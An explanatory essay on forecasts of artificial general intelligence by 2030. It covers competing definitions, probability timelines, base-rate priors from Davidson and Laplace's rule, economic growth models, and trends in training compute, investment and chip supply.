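# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence by 2030 and the evidence behind them

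## What a forecast of AGI by 2030 claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably surpass the best human researchers at AI research during 2027. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050.

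That gap comes partly from real disagreement about the world and partly from people answering different questions. The phrase "AGI by 2030" doesn't specify what the system must be able to do, how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is by then, what has to go right in the meantime, or whether anyone outside the company that builds the system can use it.

### Definitions

Forecasters define AGI in different ways. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the word "general" to an author who needed a title for a book about broadly capable AI (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024). He now uses a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI", which includes feats such as creating new scientific theories and symphonies, to superintelligence (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice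 nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses a looser definition, while the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a definition that includes numbers. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, mostly forecasts a sequence of milestones, described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Who uses it | What the system must do | Price and release |
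|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Shane Legg | Handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | No condition |
| AGI | 80,000 Hours | Do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | No condition |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour |
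| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | Code so well that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | May exist only inside the company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | Do AI research so well that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | May exist only inside the company |
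| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | May exist only inside the company |

The ladder follows the order in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. An AC writes and runs the experiments. A SAR also has "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Neither needs to be good at law or marketing, so a forecast of SAR in 2027 is narrower than a forecast of AGI in 2027. The group expects the wider abilities to follow because a company with a SAR could use it to build better AI.

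Legg's definition is in one way the easiest in the table to meet, since most people cannot do most professional jobs, but it covers a very wide range of abilities. Under the test he proposes, a system first has to pass a battery of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings spend months looking for something ordinary that it can't do. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he gave following streaming video and remembering particular past episodes as examples of abilities that the benchmarks of the time left out.

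The same AI system can meet some of these definitions and fail others, even when judged on a single job. Suppose a tax adviser's time costs a firm $100 an hour, and an AI system prepares returns and plans the sale of family businesses better than nine in ten advisers, at $700 of computing for each hour of human work it replaces. For this job, the system meets the 80,000 Hours definition, which sets no price limit, but fails the panel's, which would set a limit of $500. If the price fell to $300 and the developer put the system on sale, it would meet the panel's definition too. It would still fall short of TED-AI if the best adviser in the country did better in disputes over untested points of law. The system might also forget in March what a client explained in January. An ordinary person would remember, so the system would fail Legg's test, but the panel's definition could allow the lapse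 as part of the 10% of tasks that a system may fail. The developer may have reached AC a year earlier with a system that no firm would trust with a tax return.

Wording of this kind can move an answer by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. People also disagree about whether AGI has already been achieved. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that it has, and Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

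Definitions do not explain the whole gap. Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve, which only evidence can settle. Hassabis is the clearest case, and his bar is higher than any in the table. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him at Davos in January 2026 saying that AGI requires every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skill. Hassabis put this five to ten years away, and a few months later he gave a date of 2030, give or take a year. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, shares the definition but thinks AGI this decade is out of the question. The forecasting panel had a lower bar than either man, yet its median was about twenty years later than Hassabis's date.

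### Probabilities and dates

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats the probability Anthropic had in mind as an open question, because some of the company's statements read as if it thinks the outcome is more likely than not, while others are harder to interpret. A forecast that gives a date but no probability is hard to score afterwards.

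Careful forecasters give a probability distribution, which they call a timeline. They assign a probability to AGI arriving in each future year and to it never arriving. The median is the date by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year. Both depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

If a forecaster puts the hazard rate at a steady 10% a year from January 2027, the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without AGI is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. That leaves a 34% chance of AGI by then. (Even odds would need a hazard rate of about 16%.) The forecast gives 2027 a 10% chance, 2028 a 9% chance (a tenth of the remaining 90%), and each later year a little less. The most likely year is therefore 2027, even though the forecaster is 90% sure that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is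 in 2033.

80,000 Hours argues that the real hazard rate will drop if AI able to contribute to AI research has not arrived by some point between 2028 and 2032. AI has improved quickly because companies have been multiplying the computing power and the number of researchers behind it, and neither can keep growing at the present pace much beyond 2030. A second invented forecaster, who puts 15% on each year to 2030 and 3% on each year after that, shows how such a drop affects a timeline.

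| | 10% every year | 15% a year to 2030, then 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 34% | 48% |
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2027 |
| Median | 2033 | 2032 |
| Chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 | 8% | 28% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 90% | 2048 | 2085 |

The medians differ by one year, but the dates in the last row differ by 37. Statisticians call that long stretch of late dates a right tail, and real forecasts have one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% only by 2085, close to the second column. He has since moved his dates earlier.

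The distribution has a long right tail because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed for many reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He discusses several possible causes of delay: training data becomes scarce near the top of the human range, systems may need a kind of continuous learning that workarounds can't supply, and computing power may run short around 2028 and matter more than he supposes. He allows for dates past 2045 mainly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". Similarly, Lifland's model put the AC median in late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032 in his December forecast, mostly in case the model had mistakes he had not found or training data ran short.

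In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers confused the mode of a forecast, its most likely year, with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027. A note added later explained that 2027 had been the group's most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. The group then released a new model with later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output, which was the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and reported a delay of about three years. By the group's account, the Guardian,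 the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror made the same comparison.

Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The coverage was roughly right that the dates had slipped by three years, but wrong to imply that the authors had ever been confident of 2027. They accept some of the blame because they never displayed their old medians prominently.

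A scenario is also a poor guide to its authors' probabilities because it has to be specific. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team chose what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then had to fill in details it knew were individually improbable. The goals the AIs end up with in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Even five independent details with a 50% chance each have only about a 3% chance of all coming true.

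### Conditions and deployment

Most short timelines depend on conditions that people often omit when they repeat the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, assumed no pandemic, nuclear war or comparable catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious break in supply chains. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and 80,000 Hours gives transformative AI roughly a 40% chance of arriving within the next few years "absent a major pause".

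To turn this into a forecast of what will actually happen, a forecaster also needs the chance that something slows development and the chance of AGI by 2030 if it does. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 50% if development continues at full speed, the chance that a war or an agreed pause slows it at 30%, and the chance of AGI by then despite the slowdown at 15%. The overall figure is 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 15%, or just under 40%. Another forecaster who agrees about the technology but expects no war or pause would say 50%, about ten points higher.

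The panel's 2050 date rests on a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance of that, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive if it did so before 2100, and the experts' medians were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall median near 2057. These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians need not match any single expert's view. AGI could also arrive somewhat earlier than the forecast dates, because the question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists, and agreement could come some time after the event.

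AI may be able to do a job well before it is widely used to do it. Forecasts of AC and SAR concern what a company has running internally, and Redwood Research points out that if the strongest systems stay inside, outsiders may be slow to learn whether such a forecast came true. In 2024 Legg thought AGI might come soon but called its practical deployment "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years and a 25% chance that it lasts less than three. The gap for personal computers was about twenty years. Someone can therefore consistently expect AGI in 2030 and offices still full of people in 2035.

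Other writers care about later endpoints. One that the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes is the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. He adds that people mean different things by "timelines". When comparing two forecasts, it helps to check which endpoint each one uses before asking why the years differ.

### How companies build current systems

The yearly chance depends on whether present methods will keep working. According to 80,000 Hours, companies begin with pretraining. Engineers feed text into a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the network predicts the missing or next piece of text. A training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve it, repeating this across trillions of pieces of data. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge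 but behaves erratically.

Reinforcement learning comes next. In its older form, human raters pick the most helpful of several answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more like it. Since 2024 the larger gains have come from training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI's o1, made by applying this kind of training to a related model, scored 70% in October 2024, about the same as the doctorate holders. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how well the method works when nobody can quickly check the answer, as with most of a tax adviser's advice.

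Developers can also let a finished model think for longer on each question, which uses more computing power but tends to raise accuracy. They can turn the model into an agent by giving it a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and revises the plan. Small gains in reliability at each step make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task about one time in eight, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about four times in five. This is one reason AI can seem useless at a job for years and then become useful rather suddenly.

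These forecasts rely on growth in two quantities, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and by 80,000 Hours' figures it has grown more than fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer calculations. The product of the two is effective compute, which on those figures grows about twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. A company that quadruples its computing power while its methods become three times as efficient can train a model that would have needed twelve times its original computing power with the old methods.

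Effective compute measures input, and no particular level of it defines AGI, so a forecaster needs to know how long its growth can last and how much ability each increase adds. Forecasters study spending, chip production and electricity supply to estimate how long the growth can last. To estimate the gains in ability, they extrapolate test scores and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and they measure how much AI already speeds up research at the companies that make it. They then use mathematical models to turn these figures into dates. Critics argue that current AI methods lack something that more computing power won't supply. Other forecasters start with how often comparable breakthroughs have happened, or rely on surveys and the record of earlier predictions. Because the short timelines depend on certain conditions, assessing them also requires evidence about wars, trade controls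 and whether rival states could agree to slow down.

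## Base rates: what history suggests before looking at current AI

Forecasters who begin with the latest AI results tend to give them a great deal of weight. They can keep those results in proportion by starting from a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened in the past, and then asking how far the details of the present case should change their estimate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this taking the outside view. This method is hard to apply to AGI because there is no record of how long AGI takes to build.

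Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoided the problem by imagining someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field of research. Once a year, this person learns how many AI researchers there are, how much computing power they used and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by a certain date. Statisticians call this probability a prior, because it comes before the detailed evidence. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

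### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest prior of this kind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked what chance of a sunrise tomorrow a person should give if they knew only that the sun had risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first day, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After N sunrises, the chance of another is then (N + 1) / (N + 2), as if the person had also seen two earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises this gives four in five, which is a better answer than 100%.

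For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. With 71 failures from 1956 to 2026, the chance of success in 2027 is one in 73. The chance of four more failures is 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 = 72/76, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 4/76, or about 5.3%. Davidson did the same calculation as of 2020 and got 20% for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson then argued that the rule is far too generous. It gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. Only past failures lower its estimate. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. The ten-year chance is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has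 shares the flaw of relying only on the track record. Applied to AI research without AGI, it gives even odds of AGI by 2098. Davidson's counterexample is a building that went up a month ago, which nobody expects to come down next month.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson's repair was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he called the first-trial probability. Write it as 1/a. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 / (n + a), and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

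k / (n + k + a − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case a = 2. Davidson's central choice was a = 300, which gives 4 / (71 + 4 + 299), or about 1.1%, for AGI by the end of 2030. Choosing a value for a is equivalent to giving even odds, as of 1956, of success within the first a − 1 years.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance of AGI in 2027–2030, if none by the end of 2026 |
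|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 5.3% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.4% |

Seventy-one years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI from Laplace's initial 50% to one in 73, but they reduce an initial chance of one in 1,000 only to one in 1,071. In this framework, then, a sceptic can't justify giving AGI almost no chance by pointing out that people have been trying since the 1950s. An estimate that low has to come from believing, before anyone had tried, that the work would take many centuries.

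The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate unless ancient years count as much as modern ones. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to save themselves work. With a = 300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises his figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC cuts it to 0.2% if every year counts equally. If each year instead counts in proportion to its technological progress, the years before 1956 amount to about 139 modern years, and the figure is 3.1%.

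### Where the number comes from

The forecast therefore depends mostly on *a*, the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The class he trusted most consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field sets out to build. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists advances with their dates. Physicists knew nothing of electrons in 1895 and by 1970 had a working theory of every fundamental force but gravity. Nobody had managed controlled powered flight before 1900, and by 1969 engineers had built the jumbo jet and put people on the moon. Doctors treated infections mostly with folklore in 1900 and had most of today's classes of antibiotics by 1962. The advances on the list took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

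Davidson accepts that this estimate is too high, because he chose the list from projects that succeeded. A list of great projects drawn up in 1700 would have had to include turning lead into gold. AGI may also be harder than anything on the list, or may need thousands of separate systems for separate jobs. Davidson cut the estimate to 1/300 and put the lowest defensible value at 1/3000. The dates are also partly arbitrary. Solar power's dates run from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when it supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, but an end date decades earlier or later would be just as reasonable. This single reference class has produced values of *a* from 50 to 3,000, which give chances of AGI by 2030 from 3.2% down to 0.13%.

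Two of Davidson's other reference classes set upper limits on the first-trial probability. The first assumes that history contains two technological changes that transformed work and society as AGI might, and that the chance of another rises with the pace of technical progress. The first-trial probability should then be below 1/130, because AGI must be less likely than a change of that size from any source. The second class consists of transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build. Davidson counted about ten in 2020 and expected, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. A first-trial probability above 1/100 for each would predict more than that.

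Mathematics has the best data. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took conjectures from Wikipedia and found a half-life of 117 years, which gives an open conjecture about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The sample is skewed, since some conjectures are famous because they went unsolved for so long, and people may have forgotten other old ones that were never solved. Davidson thought this class the least informative of the four, because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

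A base rate holds only while the process behind it stays the same. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for his open questions. In October, according to 80,000 Hours, AI solved hundreds of important problems, many of which had been open for decades. A mathematician who gave each of those problems a one in 170 chance at the start of the year would have matched the historical record, but the estimate would have been far too low for 2026.

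### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research, since a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and tens of thousands do now. As an alternative, Davidson counted a trial each time the total research effort put into AI grew by 1%. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required. To keep the results comparable, he set the two methods to give the same answer for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown by about 11% a year, judging by its publications, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a field growing at that average rate.

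Defining a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system makes a bigger difference. To convert these trials into calendar years, Davidson had to estimate how much growth in computing is equivalent to a given growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. He therefore treated five doublings of computing as equivalent to one doubling of research. On his figures, the computing used in the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. The last row below assumes that it has quadrupled every year since, in line with the trend that 80,000 Hours reports, and will continue to do so until 2030. Whether it does depends on money, chips and electricity.

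| Unit of trial | Failed trials to 2026, in ordinary research years | Trials in 2027–2030 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030, a = 2 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030, a = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 71 | 4 | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Research effort | 176 | 10 | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Largest training run | 233 | 26 | 10% | 4.7% |

Faster growth means more trials in the future but also more failures in the past. If trials are measured by research effort, which the calculation assumes has grown at a steady rate, the two effects cancel out under Laplace's rule, and the estimate rises only with a lower first-trial probability. Growth in compute has sped up, so the next four years contain more trials relative to the past, and the estimate rises both under Laplace's rule and with the lower first-trial probability.

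Davidson also tried starting the count much later. The argument is that nobody could have developed AGI until computers could run a program as demanding as a human brain for about two weeks, the time needed to fix its bugs. That takes about 10²¹ calculations. He paired this with a 50% chance of success by 10⁴¹ calculations, a colleague's estimate of all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution. With the twentieth century's failures excluded, fourfold yearly growth in computing gives about an 8% chance of AGI arriving from 2027 to 2030. He didn't take the biological argument literally, and he admitted that it strayed from the spirit of the exercise.

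His final estimate gave 30% of the weight each to calendar years, research effort and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, which by his definition it did. Spread evenly over the years to 2036, that leaves under 2% for the four years to 2030. However, his central case was too cautious in assuming that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2036. According to 80,000 Hours, companies are already building data centres big enough for runs costing about $10 billion.

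### Long-run economic growth

Economic history offers a different outside view. AI that could do most human work might make the economy grow many times faster than it does now. Income per person in the United States has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which leads some people to doubt that AGI is coming. But growth has sped up over a longer span. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an article for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC onwards, and found that the economy grew faster as it got bigger.

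Mathematically, growth of that kind reaches infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling of output takes 100 years, for example, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within 200 years. When Roodman fitted his model to the historical record, it implied a 50% chance that world output would be growing by 30% a year or more by 2043. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), points out that the infinity disappears if the model also tracks natural resources, and that explosive growth can then turn into collapse. He concluded that an economy of this sort is unstable and that the range of plausible futures is wide.

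Roodman's curve is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than it looks. Growth stopped accelerating around 1900, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* offers an explanation. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke after about 1880, when people had fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore it, since extra output could then pay for more AI. But if this explanation is right, explosive growth by 2043 requires something like AGI first, so using Roodman's curve to predict AGI is circular. The long historical record does weaken the objection that growth must stay steady.

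### How much evidence it would take

A prior of 1% or 5% leaves out nearly all the evidence people debate about AGI. Bayes' rule is the standard way to add it. The forecaster converts the prior to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2030 than if it doesn't.

Under Laplace's rule, the odds of AGI by the end of 2030 are 4 to 72, or 1 to 18, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the probability to 50%. With a = 300, the odds are 4 to 370, and reaching 50% requires a ratio of about 92. Starting from the compute-based figure of 4.7%, a ratio of about 20 is enough. A ratio of 92 is high but not extraordinary. A positive result on a medical test has that strength if the test detects 92% of cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people.

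In 2021, Davidson listed scientific research, writing a novel and running a company among the things AI was not close to doing as well as people. He took that gap as a reason to put the probability of AGI in the next few years below his prior. That reason is now much weaker, because AI is settling open research problems in mathematics.

Forecasters can easily count such evidence more than once, though. Suppose a forecaster decides that current test scores, the length of the tasks AI can finish and the revenue of AI companies are each five times more likely if AGI is coming by 2030. If the three were independent, the ratios would multiply to 125 and raise the probability of AGI by 2030 from 1.1% to 57%. If all three reflect the same growth in computing power, the combined ratio is nearer 5, and the probability rises to only about 5%.

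Timing is harder to predict, because one would expect rapid progress in the years before AGI whether it arrives in 2030 or 2036. With a = 300, the formula gives a 1.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 3.6% by the end of 2040. Even proof that AGI would arrive by the end of 2040, without any information about the year, would therefore raise the chance for 2030 to only about 29%. To reach 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that favors arrival this decade over the next.

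This prior may be of limited use. Davidson says that such a calculation is useless where much better information exists, such as a phone maker's announcement of a release date. His estimate of 1 in 300 is also weakly supported, so good evidence should outweigh it. Similarly, a gambler may give heads a 50% chance both for a coin she knows is fair and for one she knows nothing about, but a run of heads should change her estimate much sooner for the unknown coin.

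Defenders of the outside view reply that AI has no equivalent of the phone maker's announcement. Much of the detailed information comes from people who build AI, who know the steps they have planned but not the ones they haven't thought of, and who often have a financial stake in the answer. Earlier researchers were confident too, and some of their predicted dates passed without result. A rough prior is still a useful check on that kind of enthusiasm. Anyone who starts from it and ends at 50% by 2030 has to name the evidence that raises the odds by a factor of 18 or 92, and explain why that evidence would be unlikely to appear if AGI were going to arrive in 2036.

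## Money, chips and power: how long the inputs to AI can keep growing

Growth in the inputs to AI is the main reason to think AGI is more likely this decade than next. 80,000 Hours explains that each tenfold increase in training compute has so far brought a fairly steady gain on many tests. Going from ten data centres to a hundred therefore helps about as much as going from one to ten, but costs ten times more. If so, the pace of progress depends on how fast companies multiply their inputs, and AI is most likely to cross any given threshold when inputs are growing fastest. Inputs now grow several-fold a year, which cannot last long because money, chips, electricity and people will all run short.

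### Current growth rates

The latest figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research institute updated in November.

| Input | Latest yearly growth | Older figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold since 2020 | 4-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 | 3.3-fold since 2022, for total capacity |
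| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 | 1.3-fold |

If a developer spends 3.5 times as much on training and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, compute grows 5.2-fold, close to the measured trend. The older figure for chips, from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), covers 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush and sales of new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

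Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips. The leading companies did this by using a larger share of the chips and running them for longer, and both have limits. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, companies will reach that length around 2027.

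Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tracked the falling price of a given test score. It included only models that anyone can download, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and after dividing out the fall in hardware costs it found an improvement of about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range that extends to tenfold a year or more, and changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, concerns how efficiently later developers can match a level of ability that others have already reached, which is probably easier than reaching a new one.

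Staff numbers are a crude guide to research effort because they include salespeople. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026, up roughly 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

### The 2024 estimate and what has happened since

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines whether training compute can keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Mobile phone adoption, at its fastest, only doubled each year. The paper considers limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the delay that builds up as data passes through a larger model). It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, will probably be feasible by 2030.

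A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations is still possible, but it would be 400 times as large as the largest run with a public estimate. That run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would close the gap in a little under four years, in 2029.

A nine-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would need the equivalent of about 25 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI computing power. This assumes that training achieves a third of the H100's speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch expects Meta's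 Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, more than Hyperion is expected to have, so a developer aiming for 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably have to link several sites.

### Investment

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

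At three of the big technology companies, capital spending now exceeds the cash the business generates, so free cash flow, the difference between the two, is negative. For the quarter it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion (Wang, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European fine and a build-up of chip stocks. The rating agency S&P expects the six big spenders it covers to have negative cash flow this year and next, and to recover by 2029. They can borrow, but most of them can no longer fund spending increases from profits.

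For now, the leading AI companies can also increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by renting more of what already exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will reach about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the newer figure for chip sales, they will reach that share in just under three years, around the end of 2028.

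From then on, the two companies can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's supply quadruples too. Chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy. It doesn't predict that compute will suddenly stop growing in 2029, since even constant spending adds new and better chips every year.

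### Chips and the machines that make them

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently, its most advanced production lines made chips mostly for phone makers, so AI chip production could grow quickly by taking over that capacity. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half the capacity of those lines. One more doubling would use the rest, and growth would then depend on how fast TSMC can build factories (assuming no war cuts off Taiwan's production). TSMC has room to spend more, since its capital spending over the past five years was $150 billion, less than its four biggest indirect customers spent last quarter.

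New chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the advanced kind. Even at full capacity, ASML may be able to supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, the compute available for AI would grow about 1.5-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3). The 20% is a rough figure that 80,000 Hours takes from remarks by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, and the AI Futures Project has a similar forecast. The 30% may be too low, and if chips kept improving by 49% a year, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

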